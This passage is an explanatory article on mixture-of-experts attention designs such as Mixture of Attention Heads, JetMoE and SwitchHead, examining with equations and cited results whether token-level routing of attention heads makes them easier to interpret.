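# Mixture-of-experts attention and whether it makes attention heads easier to interpret

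## Attention heads, expert routing and what counts as interpretable

Mixture-of-experts attention is a family of designs for the attention layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers move information between them. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. An ordinary transformer runs every head for every token, whereas mixture-of-experts attention uses a small learned function, the router, to select which heads, or parts of heads, to run for each token.

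The earliest of these designs, from 2020, was meant to get better output from the same kind of model, while many later ones are meant to save computation. They also matter for interpretability, the effort to work out what a trained network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Training sets a head's weights, and researchers then have to do a good deal of work to find out what the head does. A router seems to make this easier, because it leaves a record of which heads ran for which tokens. If a head runs only on dates, that is a strong hint about its function, though such hints need to be tested.

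### What an attention layer computes

A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) analyses GPT-2 small, where this vector has 768 numbers. Each of the model's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, and each head works with vectors of 64 numbers.

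A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Take the token the head is writing to, the destination token. The head compares its query with the key of every token it could read from, the source tokens, by taking dot products. A function called the softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. If X is a table with one row per token, then for head h

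$$Q_h = XW_Q^h,\qquad K_h = XW_K^h,\qquad V_h = XW_V^h,\qquad A_h=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_hK_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

where d_head is the length of a query (64 in GPT-2 small). The table A_h is the attention pattern. Row t lists how much destination token t takes from each source token, and in a language model only token t itself and the tokens before it can have weights above zero. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix, W_O, translates the average back to the width of the residual stream.

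The usual presentation puts the results of all heads side by side in one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and observed that the same calculation is then a plain sum:

$$y=\left[A_1V_1,\;\dots,\;A_HV_H\right]\begin{bmatrix}W_O^1\\ \vdots\\ W_O^H\end{bmatrix}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}A_hV_hW_O^h$$

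Engineers prefer the long-vector version because one big multiplication runs faster. The two give identical outputs.

Routing depends on the sum form. Put a number g in front of each head's contribution to a single token t:

$$y_t=\sum_{h=1}^{H} g_{t,h}\,\left(A_hV_hW_O^h\right)_t$$

In an ordinary layer, g = 1 for every head and token. Setting g to zero for head h and token t removes that head's contribution to that token, but leaves the other heads' terms in that layer and head h's contributions to other tokens unchanged. Setting it to 0.5 halves the contribution. The value of g can differ from one token to the next, and *MoH* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one of the main designs in this family, uses a router to set it.

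This independence holds only for the addition inside one layer. Later layers take the total as input, so dropping a head changes what they receive. Heads are also trained together, and Elhage and colleagues point out that a head may give a token no weight because another head already attends to it and performs the same function.

Elhage and colleagues split each head into two halves. The product of the query and key matrices forms the query-key circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product of the value and output matrices forms the value-output circuit, which determines what the head copies from a source token and how it writes it. Yamagiwa and colleagues summarise the difference as "where" against "what". A mistake that Elhage and colleagues found in small models shows that the halves are separate. A head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" attends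 back to "keep" from either "in" or "at", and then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". It therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the value-output circuit acts only on "keep", whichever word the head is writing to.

### Experts and routers

Most mixture-of-experts models leave attention unchanged and modify the feed-forward layers, the other main type of layer in a transformer, which process each token's vector separately. A modified layer holds n feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one, and runs only k of them for any given token. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), which compared configurations across more than 2,000 training runs, describes this arrangement as standard in large language models.

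The router is usually a single matrix. Multiplying it by the token's vector gives one score per expert. A softmax makes the scores add up to one, so raising one lowers the others. A sigmoid, the other common choice, maps each score separately to a value between zero and one, so several experts can score high at once. Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores and skips the other experts. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) describes a version in which the router then rescales the remaining scores to add up to one. If four experts have softmax scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2, the first two run with gate weights of 0.625 and 0.375, and the layer adds up their outputs in those proportions. An attention layer's output is also a weighted sum over modules, and using its heads as the experts gives mixture-of-experts attention.

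Routers are hard to train with gradients, the signals networks learn from, which indicate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the gate weights of the selected experts carry a gradient but the selection itself does not. An expert that the router skips learns nothing from that token, while an expert with an early lead improves, attracts more tokens and improves again. Li and colleagues note that routers without some corrective usually end up sending tokens to a small subset of the experts. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reproduces the effect in a toy model with two experts and a built-in bias towards one of them. Without a corrective, the favoured expert soon took nearly all the load. A weak corrective barely helped, and the load spread out only when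 the corrective passed a certain strength.

The usual corrective is a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the training objective. Li and colleagues give a common form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

Here N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and P is the average probability the router gives that expert. With one expert per token, the penalty is 1 when all experts are used equally and N when the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1. Because f is computed by counting tokens, it carries no gradient, so training reduces the penalty by lowering P for the busiest experts. Jin and colleagues apply nearly the same penalty to attention heads.

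In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the exact strength of the penalty had little effect on quality over a wide range. It may matter more for interpretability. The penalty favours an equal split of tokens between heads regardless of what the tokens mean, so the resulting division of labour can be easy to interpret but need not be. For example, suppose a head would naturally handle commas, which make up a twentieth of all tokens, but the penalty favours giving each head in the layer a quarter. Training then has a reason to send that head other tokens too, whether or not they have anything to do with commas.

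### How researchers find out what a head does

The simplest method is to look at attention patterns. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic that displays the texts on which a head is most active and marks which tokens attend to which. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announces public dashboards made with this tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Some heads are trivial to read this way. For example, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes heads in which every token always attends to itself.

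A pattern shows where a head attends but not whether the model's answer depends on it. For that, one has to interfere. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how intervention on heads became a key method for establishing cause and effect. Ablation is the blunt version: set a head's output to zero, or to its average, and see what the model then gets wrong. Activation patching is more selective. Take the prompt "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", which a competent model continues with "Anna". Run the model a second time with "Anna gave a book to" at the end, so that the right continuation is "Tom". Then repeat the first run with one head's output replaced by its output from the second. If the model's preference for "Anna" drops sharply, the head was carrying information about who gave the book. In the notation of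 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the effect of a set of components S on input x is

$$s_S(x)=M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where f is the model, M measures its performance (here, how far it prefers one name to the other) and the bracket marks the replacement.

Researchers repeat this for many components, and for the connections between them, to find a circuit, the part of the network that carries out a particular task. The best-known example is the circuit for prompts like the one about Anna and Tom. *HydraHead* (2026) describes how researchers traced GPT-2 small's handling of these prompts to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they grouped into seven functional classes.

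Induction heads are the standard example of attention heads that have been successfully interpreted. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model with an induction head predicts C, because C followed B earlier. This takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector, so the vector at C records that C came after B. In the later layer, the induction head's query at the second B matches this information, so the head attends to C, and its value-output circuit raises the probability of C as the next token. Elhage and colleagues worked this out in a model with two attention layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) linked such heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt.

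The evidence on induction heads is unusually varied. According to Barez and colleagues, ablating these heads damages in-context learning in small attention-only models, and the heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves. Yamagiwa and colleagues found the connection between the two heads using only the model's weights. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that every head labelled as an induction head in Pythia-1b, an open research model, belonged to the core shared by circuits from different kinds of input.

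Even the simple description of an induction head as matching identical tokens is too narrow. Luger and colleagues found an induction head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhymes. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" because the two words share a vowel sound. It differs from a literal induction head only in this looser matching, and its value-output circuit copies in the same way.

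Attention heads are often hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that one head does several unrelated jobs. The same team examined a head that earlier work had studied because it helps measure line width. As expected, it attends from one line break to the previous one. But it also attends from the second piece of a long word to the first ("ability" to "interpret"), and from the last three digits of a year to the 1 in front of them. The internal vectors for the three behaviours formed separate clusters, so they are unlikely to be a single behaviour. The converse problem is attention superposition, in which one operation is spread over several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes this in small models.

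### Heads that a model can lose

In 2019 two groups asked how many heads a trained model needs. One of them, Voita, Talbot and colleagues, studied translation models in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. The encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, had 48 heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. On one English–Russian dataset they removed 38 of the 48 heads and lost 0.15 points of BLEU, a score for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. On a dataset of film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score.

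The heads that survived longest had recognisable roles. Some attended to the neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. Others followed grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, more accurately than a rule based on position. In the subtitle model, one head in the first layer pointed to the rarest word in the sentence in 66% of the relevant cases.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained models without further training. When they removed heads one at a time, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads in their translation model changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and removing four of those eight improved it. When they removed many heads together, performance fell sharply after about 20% of the heads were gone in the translation model and about 40% in the language model BERT. Keeping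 only one head in one of the layers connecting the translation model's encoder and decoder lowered the score by at least 13.5 BLEU points.

Much of the gap between 20% and nearly 80% is probably due to retraining, which let the heads that Voita and colleagues kept take over work from the others. The figure of 38 out of 48 also comes from pruning the encoder alone, while the 20% refers to heads throughout the model. The results show that a model can often do without most of its heads, on average over a test set, but not that those heads do nothing. A head that matters for one token in a thousand would look dispensable by this measure. The gates in both studies were also fixed, so a head was either in the model for every sentence or removed. Voita and colleagues stress that their gates are "independent of the input". A router makes the gate depend on the token, which in principle lets a model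 keep heads that are rarely needed and run them only where they help.

### Five tests

The claim that routing makes attention heads more interpretable is vague, but it can be divided into five questions that an experiment can answer.

1. Description: can one describe when the router selects a head?
2. Prediction: does the description predict selections on new text?
3. One job: does the head do a single job when it runs?
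4. Ablation: does removing the head have the effect that the description predicts?
5. Circuit size: is the circuit for a task smaller than in a dense model, one that runs every head for every token?

The description test, the easiest to run, involves collecting the tokens that a router most often sends to a head and looking for a pattern, such as digits or verbs. People readily find patterns, however, and Barez and colleagues list hand-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's chronic problems. A suitable baseline is a router with random weights. Similar tokens have similar vectors, so even a random router will tend to send them to the same head and produce lists that look orderly.

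Prediction therefore needs its own test. The head that links the digits of a year shows how a sensible description can fail. Luger and colleagues' initial evidence all suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999, which the model splits into a 1 and three further digits. When they tested the years one by one in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They had found no sign of this limit in the attention patterns or in a finer analysis of individual examples. To test a description of a router, researchers would write it down, use it to predict the router's choices on text that played no part in writing it, and count the correct predictions. They would need to compare that count with a simple baseline, because if a router selects some head for 75% of tokens, guessing that it always selects that head is right 75% of the time. Barez and colleagues propose a similar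 measure for explanations in general, based on how much better people predict a model's behaviour with the explanation than without it.

A head can do more than one job even if we can predict when it runs, because the router determines only when it runs. A head that runs only on digits might add up sums in one context and complete dates in another. Luger and colleagues suggest a demanding check for polysemantic heads: split the head into several, each with one behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original. Showing that a head has only one job is also hard. Another of their heads seemed at first to pick answers to multiple-choice questions, but on wider text it seemed to find whatever content the model was about to repeat. Their best guess is that this is one job, but they were not fully convinced because they had no description precise enough to check against examples.

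The ablation test checks a description such as "this head handles dates" by removing the head, which should hurt performance on dates but do little harm elsewhere. Barez and colleagues call these two conditions necessity and specificity, and for necessity they recommend a comparison with random components of the same size. If removing the head has no effect, the result is ambiguous because another head may compensate for the missing one, as the 2019 work shows. Routing adds a complication, since removing a head can change which heads later routers select.

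Circuit size is the measure closest to what interpretability researchers hope to gain, which is less to examine for each task. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because it depends heavily on the method used to find the circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, one popular method needed between 1.5 and 5 times as many connections as another to reproduce the model's behaviour about equally well. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the overlap between circuits for different tasks also varies with the method. A fair comparison would therefore use one method on both models, stop at the same degree of faithfulness to the original behaviour, and pair the routed model with a dense one that performs the task equally well. Otherwise, a smaller circuit may only reflect a different method or a model that is worse at the task.

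## Mixture of Attention Heads: a router picks heads for each token

Pruning studies in 2019 suggested that a model can do without most of its heads on most inputs. *A Mixture of h-1 Heads is Better than h Heads* (Peng, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) kept every head but trained the model to weight them according to the input. In 2022, a second group trained a model to select heads for each token and skip the rest. Most designs in this family build on the 2022 method, but the 2020 one already shows how hard it is to tell whether heads have specialised.

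### Weighting groups of heads

Peng and colleagues started from a piece of algebra. An ordinary attention layer adds up the outputs of its h heads, which we can call H₁ to H_h. Now form h groups, each containing every head but one. Every head belongs to h − 1 of these groups, so adding up all the groups counts each head h − 1 times, and dividing by h − 1 gives back the original output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h}H_i=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\frac{1}{h}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{h}{h-1}\sum_{j\neq i}H_j}_{\text{expert }i}$$

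On this reading, an ordinary layer is already a mixture of h experts, in which each expert has a gate weight of 1/h whatever the input. Peng and colleagues replaced the constant 1/h with weights g₁ to g_h, which add up to one and which a small network computes from the input. Collecting the terms for each head shows what this does:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{h}g_i\cdot\frac{h}{h-1}\sum_{j\neq i}H_j=\sum_{j=1}^{h}\frac{h}{h-1}\,(1-g_j)\,H_j$$

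With eight heads, a weight of 1/8 on expert 2 leaves head 2 at its normal strength. A weight of 0.3 reduces head 2 to 0.8 times its normal strength, and a weight of zero raises it to about 1.14 times. So a high weight on expert 2 means that the layer relies less on head 2. This is easy to forget when reading lists of what "expert 2" responds to.

The weighting network averages the vectors of all the tokens in the sentence (or, in a language model, the latest 100 tokens). Every token in a sentence therefore gets the same weights. The trained model also runs all its heads, so the design saves no computation.

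When Peng and colleagues trained the experts and the weighting network together, the weights stayed close to equal and the model overfitted its training data. They therefore alternated between two kinds of step. In one, they froze the experts, let the layer output the weighted combination, and updated only the weighting network. In the other, they froze the weighting network, drew one expert at random with the weights as probabilities, and updated only that expert. Drawing expert 2 means dropping head 2 for that example, so these steps resemble dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Here, though, the chance of dropping a head depends on the input.

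The model scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English–German test, against 27.6 for the paper's own standard transformer. A model that dropped heads at random but kept the weights equal scored 27.7, and one that learned its weights but trained everything together scored 27.5. The improvement therefore seems to need both the learned weights and the alternating schedule. Retraining only the weighting networks on translated talks, with every head frozen, raised BLEU on that material from 29.3 to 30.1, while retraining the whole model raised it to 31.8. Reweighting fixed heads can evidently provide some of the gain from adapting the whole model to a new kind of text.

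It is less clear whether the heads specialised. Peng and colleagues measured the entropy of the weights, which is highest when all weights are equal. Eight equal weights give 2.08, joint training gave 2.02, and the alternating schedule gave 1.91. An entropy of 1.91 is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over between six and seven experts, so the strengths of the heads change only a little for most sentences.

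They then used only the highest-weighted expert in each layer, which lowered BLEU by 0.3. The same restriction lowered the jointly trained model's score by 0.7, and using a random expert lowered the equal-weights model's score by 0.8. This suggests that the weights carry some information about which head can be left out for a given sentence. The most useful control, a random expert in the same trained model, is missing.

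Finally, they listed the tokens most strongly associated with each expert in the encoder's first layer. For expert 2 these were "bell", "zero", "computing", "decentralized" and "reuters", which they took to be mostly computing terms. By the algebra above, this list describes sentences for which the layer gives head 2 less weight. They found it hard to see a clear pattern for most of the other experts.

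### Choosing heads token by token

*Mixture of Attention Heads* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) chooses heads for each token instead of for each sentence. Its layer holds N experts, each a single attention head, and runs k of them for each destination token.

The router is the usual single matrix, W_g, followed by a softmax and top-k selection. If x_t is the vector of token t and G_t is the set of selected experts, the probabilities p and the rescaled gate weights w are

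$$p_{i,t}=\mathrm{softmax}_i(x_tW_g),\qquad w_{i,t}=\frac{p_{i,t}}{\mathrm{detach}\big(\sum_{j\in G_t}p_{j,t}\big)}$$

Detaching the denominator keeps its value the same but makes training treat it as a constant. In the earlier example, four experts have probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the layer keeps the first two. Their gate weights are 0.625 and 0.375 with or without detachment, but the gradients differ. Without detachment, the weights depend only on the ratio of the two kept probabilities, so the prediction error can shift weight between the chosen experts but has no effect on the scores of the skipped ones. With detachment, training can also raise or lower both kept probabilities together, and because all four probabilities add up to one, the skipped experts' scores change too. Zhang and colleagues write that this helped the router in practice, though they give no comparison.

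Each selected expert then works as an attention head, and the layer adds up the results:

$$y_t=\sum_{i\in G_t}w_{i,t}\;\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_tW_Q^{\,i}\,(XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)XW_V\,W_O^{\,i}$$

Each expert i has its own query and output matrices, but all the experts in a layer share one key matrix and one value matrix. Sharing them reduces computation. The router picks different heads for different tokens, so a sentence usually uses nearly every expert in the layer. If each expert had its own keys and values, the model would have to compute almost all of them for every source token, and much of the saving from routing would disappear. With shared matrices, it computes one key and one value per token, and each additional active expert adds only a query, an attention pattern and an output projection.

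Sharing also limits how the experts can differ, because they all use the same value vectors. Each expert can attend to different source tokens, and its output matrix can ignore or transform parts of what it collects, but it cannot extract anything from a token that the shared value matrix leaves out. Two experts with the same attention pattern collect the same average and differ only in how they write it to the residual stream. In an ordinary layer, each head has its own value matrix, so a head that copies names and a head that tracks grammar can extract different information from the same token. SwitchHead later routed the value and output matrices instead and compared its design directly with this one.

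Two penalties keep the router in order during training. One is the load-balancing loss described earlier, which Zhang and colleagues gave a weight of 0.01. The other, the router z-loss, has a weight of 0.001 and discourages very large router scores, which can make training unstable. If s_{i,t} is the score of expert i for token t before the softmax, and T is the number of tokens, then

$$\mathcal{L}_z=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{s_{i,t}}\Big)^2$$

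Zhang and colleagues tried five combinations of the two penalties on each of three configurations, and within a configuration the choice never changed BLEU by more than 0.24 points. The highest-scoring of the fifteen runs had, in effect, no penalty. It used all eight experts in a layer for every token, so their shares of the tokens were equal and the load-balancing loss was constant. That run therefore provides no evidence about routers that select only some of their experts.

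### What selection gained

The translation results below give computation in multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), a hardware-independent count of the arithmetic a model performs. Parameter counts are for the English–German models.

| Model | Active heads per layer | Parameters | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | MACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, base | all | 65M | 27.3 | 38.1 | 604M |
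| Mixture of Attention Heads, base | 8 of 8 | 65M | 28.4 | 42.5 | 628M |
| Ordinary transformer, big | all | 210M | 29.3 | 43.2 | 2,090M |
| Mixture of Attention Heads, big | 16 of 32 | 200M | 29.4 | 43.7 | 1,220M |

The base model runs all eight of its experts for every token, so it does not select among them. At most, it tests whether token-dependent gate weights help, and that test is confounded because its heads also use vectors of 128 numbers, twice the usual 64, and share their keys and values. Much of the large gap on English–French also comes from training. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes an ordinary transformer of the same depth with a better initialisation, which reached 41.5 BLEU on that pair with 604M MACs. The base model beats it by 1.0 BLEU on English–French and 0.7 on English–German.

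The big model does select heads, and it matches the big transformer with 58% of the arithmetic. A much deeper transformer, with 60 encoder layers, beat it on both language pairs with about twice the computation. The time saved was also smaller than the reduction in MACs, because the code spent extra time copying data in memory.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of selection on English–German translation by varying the pool of heads available to the router while keeping eight active heads of width 256. Pools of 8, 16 and 32 heads scored 28.7, 28.4 and 28.8 BLEU. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell only from 4.51 to 4.44, while the parameter count more than doubled, from 87M to 200M. Running more heads made a much bigger difference. With a pool of 32, using 4, 8 and 16 heads gave 27.5, 28.8 and 29.4 BLEU.

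Selecting heads from a larger pool helped more on a second task, predicting hidden words in Wikipedia articles. The models again used eight active heads of width 256, and perplexity fell from 4.64 with a pool of 8 to 4.48 with 16, 4.25 with 32 and 4.21 with 64. All four used about 9 billion MACs, but the model with the largest pool had almost three times as many parameters as the one with the smallest. An ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 4.95 with 51M parameters and 6.55 billion MACs.

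These comparisons also matter for interpretability. If a router's choice of heads has little effect on the output, training does little to make that choice meaningful. This concern applies most to the translation model, whose experts Zhang and colleagues went on to interpret.

### Reading the experts' favourite tokens

Zhang and colleagues say the design offers a new perspective on interpretability because the router sorts the heads by use. They support this by counting how often each expert runs and listing the tokens associated with it.

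The count covers the fourth encoder layer of the big model. The busiest expert has a load of about 5%, the least busy about 1%, and most lie between 2% and 4%. Zhang and colleagues describe these as percentages of tokens, but they must be percentages of all selections, because each token selects half of the experts and the average expert must run for half of the tokens. With 16 selections per token, a 5% load means an expert runs for about 80% of tokens, and a 1% load means about 16%. The loads do not support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the experts have different roles and process substantially different groups of tokens, because most experts run for a third to two-thirds of all tokens and so must overlap a great deal. The load-balancing loss would even out the loads in any case.

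The token lists are more suggestive. They come from the first encoder layer of a different model, with heads twice as wide as those of the big model in the table. Zhang and colleagues show the lists for six of its 32 experts. Expert 10's list has place names such as "Kaliningrad", "Freiburg" and "Jesolo", and expert 23's has personal names such as "Marx", "Donald" and "Socrates". Two experts have lists of technical terms ("JPEG" and "DSL" for one, "Excel" and "Outlook" for the other). Expert 29's list has adverbs such as "tastefully" and "heavily", and expert 24's has words for people's reactions, such as "supportive" and "excitement". These lists are much easier to read than those of Peng and colleagues.

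Both groups ranked tokens by pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. Peng and colleagues take its logarithm, as is usual, and Zhang and colleagues print it without one, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For token a and expert i,

$$\text{score}(a,i)=\frac{p(a,i)}{p(a)\,p(i)}$$

Suppose a text has 100,000 tokens and an expert runs for half of them. "Freiburg" occurs ten times, and the router picks the expert every time. Its score is 0.0001 / (0.0001 × 0.5) = 2, the highest possible for this expert. The word "the" occurs 5,000 times, and the router picks the expert for 3,000 of them, so its score is 0.03 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 1.2. The list has "Freiburg" at the top and omits "the".

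Yet "the" accounts for 3,000 of the expert's 50,000 runs and "Freiburg" for ten. Even if the text contained 200 place names and the expert ran for every one, they would make up only 0.4% of its runs. "This expert handles place names" would be true but incomplete, and nearly useless for predicting when the expert runs. The score also favours rare words. A word that occurs once gets the maximum score of 2 if the router picks the expert for it, and if the router decided by coin toss, about half of all such words would get that score. Zhang and colleagues mention no minimum frequency, and entries such as "Costasur" and "Jarzembowski" are unlikely to be common.

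The score also leaves out gate weights. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) raises this objection to studies that count selections of feed-forward experts, because an expert with a small weight contributes little to the output but counts as much as any other. This is a particular concern here because 16 heads share the weight for each token. The lists also cover only the destination token. They show that expert 10 tends to run on place names, but not which other tokens it attends to or what it outputs.

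Another problem with using the first layer is that no attention layer has run before it, so the router's input vectors contain a token's identity and position but nothing about its context. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a linear router will send similar vectors to similar experts, so the specialisation comes from the vectors rather than the routing. Their evidence concerns feed-forward experts, but the router in Mixture of Attention Heads is also linear. The random-router baseline described earlier matters most here, and neither Peng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried it.

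In the other encoder layers, Zhang and colleagues write, "it is hard to find clear patterns". Those heads may still have distinct roles, because deeper in the network each vector also describes the token's surroundings. For example, a head that ran on the subject of every sentence would produce a list of unrelated nouns. Lists of single tokens have also been unreliable for studying feed-forward routers. According to *RouterInterp* (2026), the degree of specialisation found in earlier studies of this kind varied dramatically.

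Of the five tests set out earlier, Mixture of Attention Heads passes the description test for six experts in one layer, though without a baseline. Zhang and colleagues did not predict the router's choices on new text or remove an expert to see what errors the model would make. The second experiment would have taken little compute, since switching off expert 10 and retranslating sentences with and without place names requires no retraining.

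### JetMoE and the models before it

Later versions of the design mostly made the routed unit bigger. *Sparse Universal Transformer* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used it in a translation model that applies the same layer repeatedly. Each expert had several heads instead of one, and the router switched them on or off as a group. This scored 29.2 BLEU on English–German, against 28.7 with single-head experts. The paper also lists tokens for individual feed-forward experts, some with clear themes such as pronouns and word endings, but it has no such lists for the attention experts.

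Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, brought routed attention to language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each layer had 16 attention experts, of which two or four ran for each token. Their routing analysis found that similar kinds of text use similar experts, but again it covered only the feed-forward experts. They also ran the closest thing to an ablation test in this line of work. They fine-tuned the model on Python code with a penalty that concentrates the work on fewer modules, then deleted the modules it rarely used. The model lost 40% to 50% of its parameters and wrote code about as well as before, so how often a module runs is a usable guide to whether a task needs it. But they deleted attention and feed-forward modules together and tested only programming, so it remains unknown whether the deleted heads mattered for anything else.

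In *Dense Training, Sparse Inference*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained models with every expert running and afterwards kept only the experts whose router probability passed a threshold, so the number could vary from token to token. In a model with about 3 billion parameters, the attention layers kept more than 60% of their experts active, while the feed-forward layers were far sparser. At that rate, skipping attention experts could take longer than running them all, and Pan and colleagues left all of them on for their speed tests. The comparison is a little unfair to attention, which had 8 large experts per layer against 32 small feed-forward ones, because a larger expert is more likely to contain something useful for a given token. *BAM! Just Like That* (2024) dropped selection in attention altogether. Its router weights every attention expert for every token, which the paper calls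 crucial to beating its baseline. Each expert also has its own keys and values.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2024) returned to selection in *JetMoE* and used the design in an openly released language model, JetMoE-8B. Each of its 24 layers has eight attention experts and eight feed-forward experts, and separate routers pick two of each for every token, so only about 2.2 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters are active for each token. Each attention expert contains 16 heads with their own query and output matrices. All eight attention experts in a layer share 16 sets of keys and values, one for each head position. Heads in the same position in different experts therefore read the same value vectors.

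Training JetMoE-8B took 1.25 trillion tokens and 30,000 H100 GPU hours, and cost less than $100,000. The model averaged 53.0 on the benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking at the time. Llama 2 7B, a dense model from Meta, averaged 51.0, and DeepSeekMoE 16B, which routes only its feed-forward layers, averaged 51.1. But on HumanEval, one of the two programming tests, JetMoE-8B solved 14.6% of the problems, while DeepSeekMoE solved 25.0%.

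We don't know how much of this is due to the attention experts. The three models differ in both training data and design, and Shen and colleagues say that their budget did not allow them to test any part of the architecture separately. They also report no analysis of routing for either the attention or the feed-forward experts. The model is public, so others could log its routing choices, but those choices are coarse. For each token and layer, the router picks one of 28 possible pairs of experts, and each pair switches on 32 heads at once, so even a perfectly predictable choice would not show what any one head does.

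## SwitchHead: routing the value and output projections

Mixture of Attention Heads limits the computation that routing requires by making all the heads in a layer share their keys and values. In *SwitchHead* (Csordás, Piękos and colleagues, 2023), every head instead runs for every token, and routers choose the value matrices the head uses to extract information from one token and the output matrices it uses to write that information to another. A layer then needs only a few attention patterns. The drawback for interpretability is that what a head copies depends on routing choices at two different tokens.

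### Why selecting whole heads saves so little

Csordás and colleagues offered three guesses about why language models need dozens of heads. Each operation in a layer may need several inputs at once. The heads may be specialised, so that each operation uses a different few. Or having extra heads may raise the chance that some turn out well, since heads start training from different random weights. If the second or third guess is right, a model could skip some of its heads at any given moment.

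The simplest way to route tokens to attention heads is to score every head at each destination token and use only the K highest-scoring heads. In preliminary experiments, this worked for language modelling on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. But it is hard to save much computation this way, because each entry in an attention pattern depends on both a source and a destination token, while the choice of head depends only on the destination.

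Suppose a layer has ten heads and every token selects two. When the model processes "Paris" near the start of a text, it is not yet known which heads later tokens will use to read from it. If later tokens selected heads at random, the chance that none of 20 tokens selected a particular head would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The model would therefore need a key and a value for "Paris" in nearly every head. It could still skip some queries, attention scores and output projections, but in the worst case it would compute as many keys and values as a dense model.

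### Separate choices at the source and the destination

In SwitchHead, the routing happens inside each head. Each head has one query matrix and one key matrix, as usual, but E value matrices and E output matrices, which are the experts. At each source token, a router scores the head's value experts, and the model runs the K with the highest scores. At each destination token, another router does the same for the head's output experts. Each router uses only the vector of its own token, so the model can pick the value experts for "Paris" as soon as it reaches the word, and it never has to run the others for that token.

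Csordás, Irie and colleagues wrote the calculation out in full in *MoEUT* (2024), which reuses SwitchHead attention in a larger design. For a single head, let S_j be the set of value experts selected at source token j, and D_i the set of output experts selected at destination token i. Then

$$v_j=\sum_{e\in S_j} g^{\text{src}}_{j,e}\;x_jW_V^{e},\qquad y_i=\sum_{f\in D_i} g^{\text{dst}}_{i,f}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O^{f}$$

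where the two g's are gate weights and A is the head's attention pattern. The layer adds up the results of its heads in the usual way.

The gate weights are sigmoid scores, and Csordás and colleagues found that SwitchHead trained well without a load-balancing loss. Such a loss could have kept the experts from specialising cleanly.

The word "head" also needs a new definition here, because Csordás and colleagues use it for one computed attention pattern. In Mixture of Attention Heads, each expert is a head, whereas in SwitchHead each head contains experts. The two designs are easy to confuse. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient language models, describes SwitchHead as activating only some of its heads for each token, which is the design Csordás and colleagues rejected.

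### What does this head copy?

An ordinary head has a fixed value-output circuit, which shows fairly directly how attending to a word affects the model's prediction. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes how to turn this circuit into a table by combining it with the matrices that convert words into vectors and vectors back into word scores. For each word the head could attend to, the table lists how much the head would directly raise or lower the score of every possible next word. A head that copies names would have large positive entries where the attended word and the next word are the same name.

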